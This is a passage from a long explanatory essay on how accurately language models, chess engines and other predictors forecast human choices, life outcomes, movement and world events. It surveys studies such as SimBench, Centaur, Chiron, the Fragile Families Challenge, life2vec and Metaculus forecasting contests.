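The questions were probably easier in Park and colleagues' study too. They estimated that the interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues' studies often put people in new situations, and their earlier answers may have revealed little about how they would react.

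But Park and colleagues' best simulations did capture some individual differences. For a subset of 200 participants, the simulations agreed with the person they represented 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues' twins, by contrast, were closer to the generic answers than to those of the people they represented. The evidence suggests that a language model can learn a good deal about someone's stable attitudes from a long interview. There is much less evidence that it could predict the same person's reaction to something new.

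### Why groups are easier

A predictor can be wrong about everyone in a group and still be right about the group. In this invented example, four pharmacists rate how likely they would be to accept a job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Real rating | Predictor C | Predictor D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Ben | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Chloe | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Dev | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| **Average rating** | 50 | 50 | 60 |
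| **Average error per person** | | 15 | 10 |

Predictor C makes larger errors about individuals than Predictor D does, but some of its ratings are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel in the average. Predictor D's ratings are all 10 points too high, so its average is also 10 points too high.

Averaging predictions over a large group nearly eliminates errors that differ between people, but leaves any shared bias. If every prediction has the same bias b, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of s, the typical error in the average for n people is √(b² + s²/n). With no bias and s = 20, the typical error is 20 points for one person, 2 for a hundred people and 0.2 for ten thousand. With a bias of 5 points, the typical error for ten thousand people is still about 5 points.

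Simulating more people, like sampling more conversations with Maria, therefore doesn't remove the model's bias, and it can make the result more misleading. In an example from Hou and Wang, 45 per cent of real people would answer yes, but each simulated person has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true figure 81 per cent of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11 per cent of the time with 1,000, because the interval is narrower.

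People's inconsistencies cancel out in an average, just as a predictor's independent errors do. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman notes that human behaviour in psychology experiments is often so noisy that no model could predict it very accurately. But when Toubia and colleagues asked participants twice whether they would buy various products at various prices, the share who would buy at each price was practically the same both times, even though people often changed their answers between sessions.

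Experiments also remove some of the shared bias. If predictor D is 10 points too high for both the original job offer and a better-paid one, its estimate of the extra pay's effect is exactly right. This may be one reason GPT-4 predicted experimental effects well even though language models are often wrong about the level of opinion. On a typical outcome, the average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins was about 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Asking ten random people would give about as good an estimate. Hou and Wang cite a test on recent questionnaires in which the simulated share of people choosing each answer was wrong by about 12 percentage points on average.

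A predictor can also get an average right while being wrong about smaller groups. Suppose 30 per cent of younger pharmacists and 70 per cent of older ones would accept an offer, and there are equally many of each. A predictor that gives 50 per cent for both groups gets the total right but misses the difference between them. In practice, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

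A forecaster can estimate a shared bias by asking some real people the same question and measuring how far off the predictions are. Hou and Wang describe a test on dietary data in which combining real and simulated answers this way helped about as much as adding 14 per cent more real people to the sample. The gain is modest, but it may matter to a recruiter for whom each real answer is expensive.

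### Answers and actions

Most of these studies measured what people said when their answers had no consequences. Maria could say in a survey that she would happily move to Bristol and then stay in Leeds. The models predicted less accurately when people's answers had consequences.

Park and colleagues' participants also played five games for real money, including one where they decided how much to share with another player. Interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.29 with the full personal record and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28. The participants' behaviour was fairly stable, with a difference of only 0.21 between their first choices and those they made two weeks later. Either the interviews and surveys didn't reveal what guided those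 choices, or the model couldn't use that information. The simulated players were also more inclined than real people to maximise their own earnings.

Li and Ji's experiment included a task in which participants could get up to eight trees planted. The models' average error for individuals on this task was 41 to 43 points out of 100, compared with 15 to 18 for beliefs and support for policies. The models also overestimated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and trees planted was only 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 in answers from GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, and rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji told the model to reason from values to behaviour.

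The models apparently inferred much of the behaviour from the attitudes. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue against the original point, predicted belief generally fell, as it should, but predicted tree planting didn't change in any consistent direction.

A survey also gives the predictor the exact question and a short list of possible answers. The manager in Bristol has no such list of what might happen in Maria's week, and any list would probably leave out her mother's illness. Accuracy on a survey doesn't show whether a model could forecast someone's future wages or home ownership, which depend on employers, lenders and luck as well as on the person.

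*A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test on the real behaviour of about 330,000 customers. The bank used digital twins to help personalise two kinds of financial offer, and more customers responded than to its usual messages. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the new process. A higher response rate also doesn't show that the twins predicted which customers would respond.

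## Whether more capable systems predict people better

GPT-4, which made many of the predictions in these experiments, is far behind today's language models. A newer model might predict people better because it is more capable, but it might not, because doing a task well and knowing how other people do it are different skills. A professor of mathematics may be worse than a primary school teacher at guessing which wrong answer a seven-year-old will give.

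### Chess engines and human moves

Chess is a good first test because computers play far better than any person and websites record the moves of people at every level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used positions from games on the website Lichess to measure how often a program's preferred move matched the human's. They left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with little time left.

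Stockfish's move matched the human's 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, matched the human's move up to 46 per cent of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a similar network, Maia, on human games instead. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between people of about the same rating. Maia matched up to 52.9 per cent of moves, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had trained on.

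Stronger engines predicted people's moves somewhat better. The weakest version of Leela never matched more than 26.3 per cent of moves, and accuracy rose with each stronger version. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted nearly everyone, including weak players, better than weaker versions did. Even weak players find many good moves, so a program that finds good moves will often match theirs. But looking ahead, which makes a program play better, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

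The comparison is a little unfair because the engines choose the move they rate highest, not the one a human is most likely to play. The result shows that skill at chess doesn't automatically bring skill at predicting chess players, but it leaves open whether a very strong player who tried to predict them would succeed.

More recent networks have widened the gap. The table combines test results from *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The two papers used different positions, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

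| Program | Learned mainly from | Match in Siu and Istead's test | Match in Monroe and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Games against itself | 43.1% | |
| Maia | Human games | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human games | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | General text | | 53.7% |
| Allie | Human games | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Human games | | 57.1% |

Monroe and colleagues trained a network design on human chess games to produce Maia-3, which predicts human moves. The same design, trained on Leela's games against itself, made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The better design improved both prediction and play, and the training data determined which skill the network learned. Size mattered less, since the smallest version of Maia-3 matched 55.4 per cent of moves with one-sixteenth of the parameters.

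Information about the game helps a good deal. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that matched 47.6 per cent of moves when it saw only the current position, and 55.2 per cent with its full inputs, including earlier moves and timing. Information about the individual has added much less. A player's style can be recognisable even if it rarely changes which move is most likely. Monroe and colleagues mention earlier research that could reliably identify a player from just a few games, but when *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) retrained Maia-2 on the games of particular strong players, average accuracy rose by only 0.5 per cent.

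### Language models of different sizes

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that more capable language models predict people better. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a then-unpublished study of anger at work. The study showed 7,665 people in 23 countries a man or woman reacting to an incident, either angrily or not, and asked them to rate that person on six characteristics, such as competence and warmth. The models predicted how anger would change each rating, separately for male and female raters and for the men and women they rated, which made 24 effects.

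The average of GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.07 for the average of GPT-3.5's and 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers. The test was easier than it sounds, which makes GPT-3.5's low score more surprising than GPT-4's high one. Gender turned out to matter little, so a good correlation mostly required ranking the six characteristics by how much anger affects them. Two groups of university students, averaged in the same way, scored 0.92 and 0.84 without any help.

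*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models on a much wider range of questions, from moral dilemmas to personality questionnaires. Each model had to predict what share of a group would give each answer. A score of 0 means the model did no better than giving every answer an equal share, and 100 means its predictions were perfect. If 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B, equal shares are wrong by 20 points. A model that predicts 60 and 40 is wrong by 10 points, half as much, so it scores about 50.

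The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, and each doubling in size added roughly the same amount to the score. Extra reasoning didn't help, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it was allowed to think before answering. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational for imitating people, who often use rules of thumb.

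Training a model to follow instructions, as developers do to make it a useful assistant, raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. This training teaches a model to give one good answer, which is a poor way to predict disagreement.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, isolated the effect of computation by testing 85 small models with the same design and source of training text. Models trained with more computation better predicted opinions in various countries, choices in psychology experiments, and people's later answers in a long-running American survey.

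In a second test, with 35 larger models, the benefit was uneven. A model's general ability accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6 per cent for Pakistanis. General ability tended to matter more for places whose cities came up more often in a sample of training text. Ziems and colleagues also don't expect scale alone to improve predictions in at least a third of the psychology experiments. Some of these involve risky choices, where the same person's willingness to take risks may change from one session to the next.

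### Expecting too much reason

Many people prefer a certain £40 to a coin toss for £100, even though the toss has a higher expected value of £50. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several leading models of the time with a large dataset of human decisions. Whether the models simulated people or predicted them, their answers were closer to the choices that maximise expected value than to the choices people had made. Peng and colleagues' digital twins later showed a similar fault.

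The same models did much better at inferring what someone wanted from that person's choices, and their inferences closely matched those that people make. People also tend to expect others to act rationally. One possible explanation is that the models learned from human writing how people *think* others behave, which is not quite how people actually behave.

This fault seems to grow with capability on some tasks but not others. Bini and Jin (2026) tested language models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs they often gave the rational answer where people go wrong. The study measured the models' own answers, not their predictions of other people's. But many simulations just ask a model to answer as a certain person would,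 so the model's own tendencies can carry over.

A model that is rational by default may still be able to imitate someone who isn't. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models play the court in historical trials at the Old Bailey in London and judge the defendant's guilt as the evidence came in. Without special instructions, the larger models roughly followed Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief. Cheng and colleagues then gave the models equations for several human biases, such as this one for people who are slow to change their minds:

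new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief under Bayes' rule

The parameter χ measures stubbornness on a scale from 0 to 1. If a juror is 40 per cent sure of guilt and the evidence should make that 80 per cent, a χ of 0.5 leaves the juror at 60 per cent. Large models could follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones mostly couldn't, though further training helped.

So greater capability seems to let a model imitate a wider range of people. But the researchers supplied the bias and its strength, both of which someone predicting a real juror would have to find out.

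### Models trained on human behaviour

A more direct approach is to train a language model on what people did. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur (*Nature*, 2025) by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards and learn from the results. Given the instructions and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next one. For people who weren't in its training data, it was more accurate than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment.

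Centaur does worse on tasks that differ more from its training. On SimBench, it scored 8.5, while the same Llama model with ordinary training to follow instructions scored 16.6. The test put Centaur at a disadvantage, because it was trained to predict one person's next choice and SimBench tests predictions of the spread of answers in a group. Still, a general model of human behaviour should be able to do both.

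Other critics doubt that such models work the way people do. Ziems and colleagues cite research showing that language models often break the limits of human cognition. A realistic model of memory should forget most of a long list of digits after seeing it once. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting choices well doesn't reveal why people made them. Suppose a man keeps turning down gambles. He may dislike losing money, or he may pick whatever comes first on the screen, where the safe option is. Both explanations predict his choices equally well until somebody puts the gamble first. A forecaster who only wants correct answers can ignore the difference only in familiar situations.

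Socrates, another family of fine-tuned models, was trained on 2.9 million answers by 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. The best version had only 14 billion parameters. On experiments left out of the training data, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the real distribution of answers than those of the model it was built from, and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's. When the training data included some conditions of an experiment and the test used the others, the improvement was 71 per cent. Human data therefore helps most when it comes from a situation close to the one being predicted.

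Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, describe a more ambitious model called Chiron, which appeared in November 2026. They started from Qwen3.6, a language model with 35 billion parameters, and trained it on three tasks at once:

- *Measuring people.* Chiron scored 109 traits, such as anxiety and conscientiousness, from a person's writing or questionnaire answers. Some of this training material was synthetic.
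- *Predicting individuals.* It predicted answers that the researchers had hidden from a person's record, with about 1.07 million such answers in 25 areas of behaviour.
- *Simulating groups.* It imitated the participants in 63 experiments. Published papers usually give only averages and spreads, so Ye and colleagues constructed imaginary participants whose answers matched those figures.

On people it wasn't trained on, Chiron predicted individual answers across 29 areas with a mean accuracy of 0.504. Ye and colleagues gave the same test to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and these frontier models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. The original Qwen model scored 0.382, so the frontier models' greater general ability added at most 0.036, while Chiron's special training added 0.122.

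However, most of that advantage depends on Chiron having trained on the area being tested. It beat the best of the other models by 0.522 to 0.425 in the 25 areas it had trained on, but by only 0.391 to 0.370 in four areas that Ye and colleagues had left out of this training.

Chiron's lead was larger for experiments. Ye and colleagues measured effects by *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) within the groups. Across 25 effects in experiments Chiron had not trained on, its average error was 0.224. The original Qwen model's was 0.798, and the frontier models' ranged from 1.254 to 3.895, so on this measure the more capable models did worse than the original Qwen.

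The reason is probably that their simulated people are too alike, a fault that also exaggerated the effects in Park and colleagues' study. Suppose a better-paid offer raises pharmacists' interest by 4 points, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20, so d is 4/20, or 0.2. If a model predicts the 4 points correctly but its simulated pharmacists have a standard deviation of only 4, d becomes 4/4, or 1. Chiron learned to reproduce the spread during training.

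This also made Chiron less likely to predict a significant effect. It correctly found no significant effect in 14 cases, compared with 2 to 5 for the other models, but it missed about ten real effects that they detected. Chiron was also better at ranking effects, which a model can do correctly even if it exaggerates them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.873 with the real effects, and no other model's exceeded 0.703.

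### A person in three numbers

Chiron describes a person with 109 traits. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, asked how few traits are enough. A *type vector* is a short list of scores, such as 2 out of 5 for altruism and 4 out of 5 for risk aversion. The researchers put the scores in a prompt, described an economic game, and asked a language model what it would do. Then they looked for the scores that brought the model's choices closest to those of real people.

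The data covered 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from classic games, including one in which players decide how far to trust a partner with money. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match people's behaviour closely.

Matching individuals is harder, because the same scores have to fit one person's choices in several games. Jackson and colleagues tried this with 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. Some people's choices could be matched using only one or two traits, while others required more, and the fit was much better for some people than for others. The best-fitting sets of scores fell into fewer than a dozen clusters, none of which combined high risk aversion with high strategic sophistication.

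The vectors also predicted play in games that hadn't been used to choose them. Jackson and colleagues set aside one game, fitted each person's scores to the others, and predicted what the person would do in the missing one. For almost everyone, these predictions compared well with those of machine-learning models built specifically to predict that game from the rest. Park and colleagues' long interviews didn't improve predictions of how people played for money. A few past choices may therefore predict this kind of behaviour better than hours of conversation, though the two studies aren't directly comparable.

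Three scores from 1 to 5 allow 125 combinations, which is about 7 bits. By Shannon's estimates, a 100-word email from Maria contains between 330 and 715 bits. The three scores therefore can't determine what she writes, though they might help a good deal in predicting whether she would risk leaving a secure job.

Seven bits help this much only because the language model already contains a great deal of information about what cautious or trusting people tend to do, and the scores just select among those possibilities. Economic games also have clear rules and few options, which makes people's choices easier to predict. Jackson and colleagues add that a good fit doesn't prove that the traits are people's real motives, since a different set of traits might fit as well or better.

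### Skill, data and a superintelligence

The chess engines and the gains from training Socrates and Chiron support the view that predicting people is a separate skill that depends on human data. Other results suggest that a capable enough system would pick up the skill from general data. GPT-3.5 matched more human chess moves than Maia-2 did, although nobody had built it for chess. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

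The second reading should be treated cautiously, because a language model's general data consists largely of things people wrote, including chess games, arguments, confessions and advice. Predicting people also seems to go with broad knowledge more than with problem-solving, since SimBench scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Leela is a clearer example of ability without human data, and in Siu and Istead's test its moves matched people's less often than those of any network trained on human games.

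A capable system may need less human data than a weak one. Siu and Istead left the chess engine Leela's network unchanged and added components that adjust its choices to suit a described player. On one set of fast games, this raised the share of moves that matched the human player's from 41.3 to 55.5 per cent. The training used about 67 million human moves, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. The real difference in data may be smaller, because one added component was a language model that already contained a lot of chess knowledge.

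A superintelligence wouldn't have to rely on its initial understanding of people. It could collect records and train a predictor, as these researchers did. Siu and Istead's full training run took about a month on two graphics cards. Obtaining the records could be harder than the training, especially for rare decisions or for people who leave few traces.

It is much less clear how accurate such a predictor could become. Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 40 times more training computation would raise accuracy in one learning experiment from 72 to 90 per cent. Raising accuracy from 65 to 70 per cent in predicting people's survey answers years later would take over 1,000 times more, and the projected trend levels off at 77 per cent. These projections extrapolate far from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, 60,000 times less than was used for the language model in the earlier cost estimate.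 They also assume that future systems will be larger versions of the same kind of model.

The models in these tests had only the information the researchers gave them. A superintelligence might choose what to find out, for instance by asking Maria the question whose answer would most help it predict her decision.

Low scores can also be due as much to variation in people's choices as to flaws in the predictor. If 60 per cent of similar players choose one move in a certain position and the rest choose another, a predictor that can't tell the players apart will be right at most 60 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure that limit for common positions by counting moves, but they can't easily measure it for an individual, because a player who sees the same position again may remember it. Maia-3's 57.1 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible score or well below it.

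## Evidence from life records, movement data and forecasting contests

It is harder to tell whether a wrong prediction is the predictor's fault when it concerns someone's life than when it concerns chess, because common chess positions come up thousands of times while a person goes through adolescence only once. One approach is to give many predictors the same records and see whether any of them succeeds.

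### Six outcomes and 160 teams

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how life had turned out for children and their families. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, and had visited the families' homes. For each of 4,242 families, the teams received 12,942 variables covering the years from the child's birth to age nine.

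The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, the main carer had lost a job, or the main carer had taken part in job training. The organisers gave the teams these outcomes for half of the families to fit their models, and scored the predictions on the other half.

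Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored the predictions by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who predicts the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors / squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average (√0.8 is about 0.89). For eviction, an R² of 0.05 means a well-calibrated model gave evicted families an average probability of eviction only five percentage points higher than it gave the rest.

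A model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a similar one, measured when the child was nine.

The teams used many different methods, yet even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. Every team did badly on the same families, especially those whose children had unusually high or low grades. Salganik and colleagues conclude that the poor results can't easily be blamed on any particular method. But all the teams learned from the same 2,100 or so families with known outcomes and had six times as many variables, which is too little data to learn complicated patterns reliably. Their agreement doesn't prove that the records contained no more predictive information.

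### Missing data, weak models and chance

Ian Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They interviewed 73 people, talking separately to each young person and their main carer about the young person's life since birth, according to the course slides *Studying Social Inequality with Data Science*. They concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) that we should expect many such outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

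Their explanation uses a standard way of splitting a prediction's error in two. Let Y be the outcome, X the data about a person, f(X) the model's prediction, and m(X) the true average outcome for everyone with the same data. Then, on average,

(Y − f(X))² = (Y − m(X))² + (f(X) − m(X))²

The last term is *learning error*, which a larger sample or a better method can reduce. The term before it is *irreducible error*, which remains even if the model has learned everything it can from X. Lundberg gave Nautilus the example of a parent's death during the child's adolescence, which no algorithm could foresee from a variable like family income.

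"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) stresses this condition and argues that nobody can establish that an outcome is unpredictable in general. If the parent died of a disease that a scan would have shown when the child was nine, the information existed then but was missing from the data. Probably no record from that time would have helped predict a lorry hitting the parent's car five years later.

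A failed prediction can therefore have three causes. For example, a hypothetical model of school grades with an R² of 0.2 leaves 80 per cent of the variation unexplained.

| Cause | Example | What would help | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | It learned a false pattern from too few families | More families, better methods | 10% |
| Missing data | Nobody recorded the parent's illness | New measurements | 40% |
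| Chance | A car accident years later | Nothing available at the time | 30% |

With these shares, a superintelligence could raise R² from 0.2 to at most 0.3 using the same records, and to at most 0.7 if it could also measure anything else it needed. The Challenge measured only the total of 80 per cent, so the real shares could be very different.

### Danish lives as sentences

A much larger sample should reduce learning error. Denmark's official registers hold dated records of the jobs, incomes, addresses and medical diagnoses of about six million people. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (December 2023), by Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues, describes life2vec, a model trained on these registers. The researchers turned each person's record into a series of events, such as a new job or a hospital visit for a broken wrist. The model learned from these series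 much as a language model learns from sentences.

In the best-known test, life2vec predicted whether people of working age would die in the four years from the start of 2016. About half of the people in the test group had died, and the model was right about 78 per cent of the time, better than life tables and several other machine-learning models.

That doesn't mean the model could tell an ordinary Dane whether they would die. Suppose one person in 100 dies in such a period, and the model is right for 78 per cent of both those who die and those who survive. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly predict 78 of the 100 deaths, but it would also wrongly predict the deaths of 2,178 survivors. Only about 3.5 per cent of the people predicted to die would do so. That is three and a half times the average risk, which is valuable to an insurer setting prices for a large group.

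Unlike eviction or poor grades, death often follows illnesses that doctors have already recorded. Life2vec's success therefore doesn't show that more data would have made the Fragile Families predictions accurate.

### How much data a language model is worth

Large language models can also make up for a small sample, because they have already learned a great deal about people in general. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measured how much data this knowledge can replace in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* They described people from a long-running American household survey to a language model and had it answer questions as each person. One description was of a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child and four years in his current manufacturing job, and one question was whether he owned his home.

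For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained conventional machine-learning models on the real answers of more and more people. The language model's *equivalent sample size* is the smallest sample with which a conventional model does at least as well:

N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM)

Here e(N) is the conventional model's average error after training on N people, and e(LLM) is the language model's. In the 2021 survey data, the equivalent sample size was about 20 people for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. A researcher who had asked 20 people what they earned could therefore have predicted wages about as well as the language model. Both numbers are well below the 2,100 or so families that the Fragile Families teams could learn from.

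A large equivalent sample size means that a conventional model needs many examples to match the predictions, which may still be inaccurate. The number also depends on which conventional model the researchers choose and how they word the question. These predictions were about people's circumstances at the time of the survey, and it is harder to forecast whether the man in Tennessee will still own his home in six years.

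### Where someone will be in an hour

Movement seems far easier to predict. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. The records showed which tower handled each call, and so roughly where the caller was. The researchers estimated that an ideal algorithm could correctly predict the tower for a typical person in up to 93 per cent of hours.

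They calculated the limit without building such an algorithm. They used the entropy of each person's movements, in the same sense in which Shannon measured the entropy of English. Suppose a person spends half of all hours at home and half at work. If the person tosses a coin every hour to decide where to be, the entropy is one bit per hour, and no predictor can be right more than half the time on average. If the person alternates between the two every hour, the entropy is zero and a predictor can always be right. So the estimate has to account for the order of the visits as well as how often the person visits each place.

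The next step turns entropy into a limit on accuracy, using a result called *Fano's inequality*. If a person has N possible locations and an entropy of S bits, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong, if all the remaining places are equally likely. Song and colleagues found a typical entropy of about 0.8 bits. With 64 locations, a Π of 0.93 gives 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.98, or about 0.79 bits, so the limit is about 93 per cent.

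Much of this predictability comes from routine. Simply guessing the place where someone was most often found at that hour of the week was right about 70 per cent of the time. People also stay put for long stretches. If Maria moves four times a day, a predictor that always guesses she is where she was an hour ago is right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83 per cent of the time. Predicting only five minutes ahead raises its accuracy to 98.6 per cent, even though it never predicts a move.

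Edin Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard removed this effect in *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2017) by asking where each person would go next, regardless of when they moved. In location data from 604 people in Copenhagen, the limit fell to 71 per cent. Another Danish study, by Andrea Cuttone and colleagues (2018), found that 20 to 25 per cent of moves were to places the person hadn't visited before in the data.

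Such moves may matter most. If Maria spends a day in Bristol for her interview, that is 24 of the about 2,160 hours in three months, so a predictor could miss the whole trip and lose only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

However, the 93 per cent limit applies only to predictors that work from the person's past locations. Someone who had read Maria's emails would know about the trip to Bristol. Xin Lu and colleagues (2013) found a limit of 88 per cent for phone users in Ivory Coast, and in one version of the test, a simple model based mainly on each person's latest location came within about a percentage point of it. When a simple model gets that close to the limit, a more intelligent predictor can gain almost nothing from the same data, though access to the person's calendar might improve its predictions a lot.

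### Bots against professional forecasters

Elections, wars and company results depend on many people at once, and a forecaster can use news, polls and prices instead of a file on each person. Contests between AI systems and human forecasters therefore test a different skill from the Fragile Families Challenge. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that most older claims that AI had matched the best humans relied on questions whose answers were already known, so a model could have come across the answers in its training text or in a search. Live contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

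The forecasting website Metaculus runs such contests. In its FutureEval series, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the procedure. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their scores on one set of questions and compares them with the professionals on another, so they can't qualify through luck on the questions that count. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots have an hour and a half and can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

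100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table shows the average scores that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports for each season. The last column converts each score into a single example, in which the professionals gave a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability in the example |
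|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. Adding more bots lowered the team's score, to −12.08 for all 274, perhaps because the weaker bots share errors that don't cancel out.

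Individual bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots already held five of the top ten places in late August. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

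The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, the top human performers. This comparison is weaker than Metaculus's because the human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute has to adjust for people and AI systems answering different questions.

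Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and that an AI system may copy the market prices it sees. On an earlier round of ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but copying is still a serious problem for any claim about foresight, because a system that repeats the market price is as accurate as the market without having predicted anything itself. Copying is a weaker explanation for the summer tie with Metaculus's professionals, because their forecasts were hidden from the bots, though the bots may have found odds elsewhere for some questions.

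The tie also fits two views of what comes next. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that trained humans are already close to the limit that chance sets on geopolitical forecasting, so AI will not meaningfully outperform them. If so, the bots should now level off. The other view is that the bots will keep improving beyond the human level. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July 2026, expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. The improvement from spring to summer was too small to favour either view. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup, which suggests they underestimated the bots, though events with a 15 per cent chance do happen.

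### How far ahead skill helps

It is hard to use these contests to test Barak and Edelman's claim that extra intelligence helps less over longer periods, because the questions resolve within months. The spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems a longer-range question: how likely was the rate of colds in the United States to halve by 2040? One estimated 7 per cent, in five minutes and for $8, and the other estimated 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is reassuring about the AI systems' methods, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

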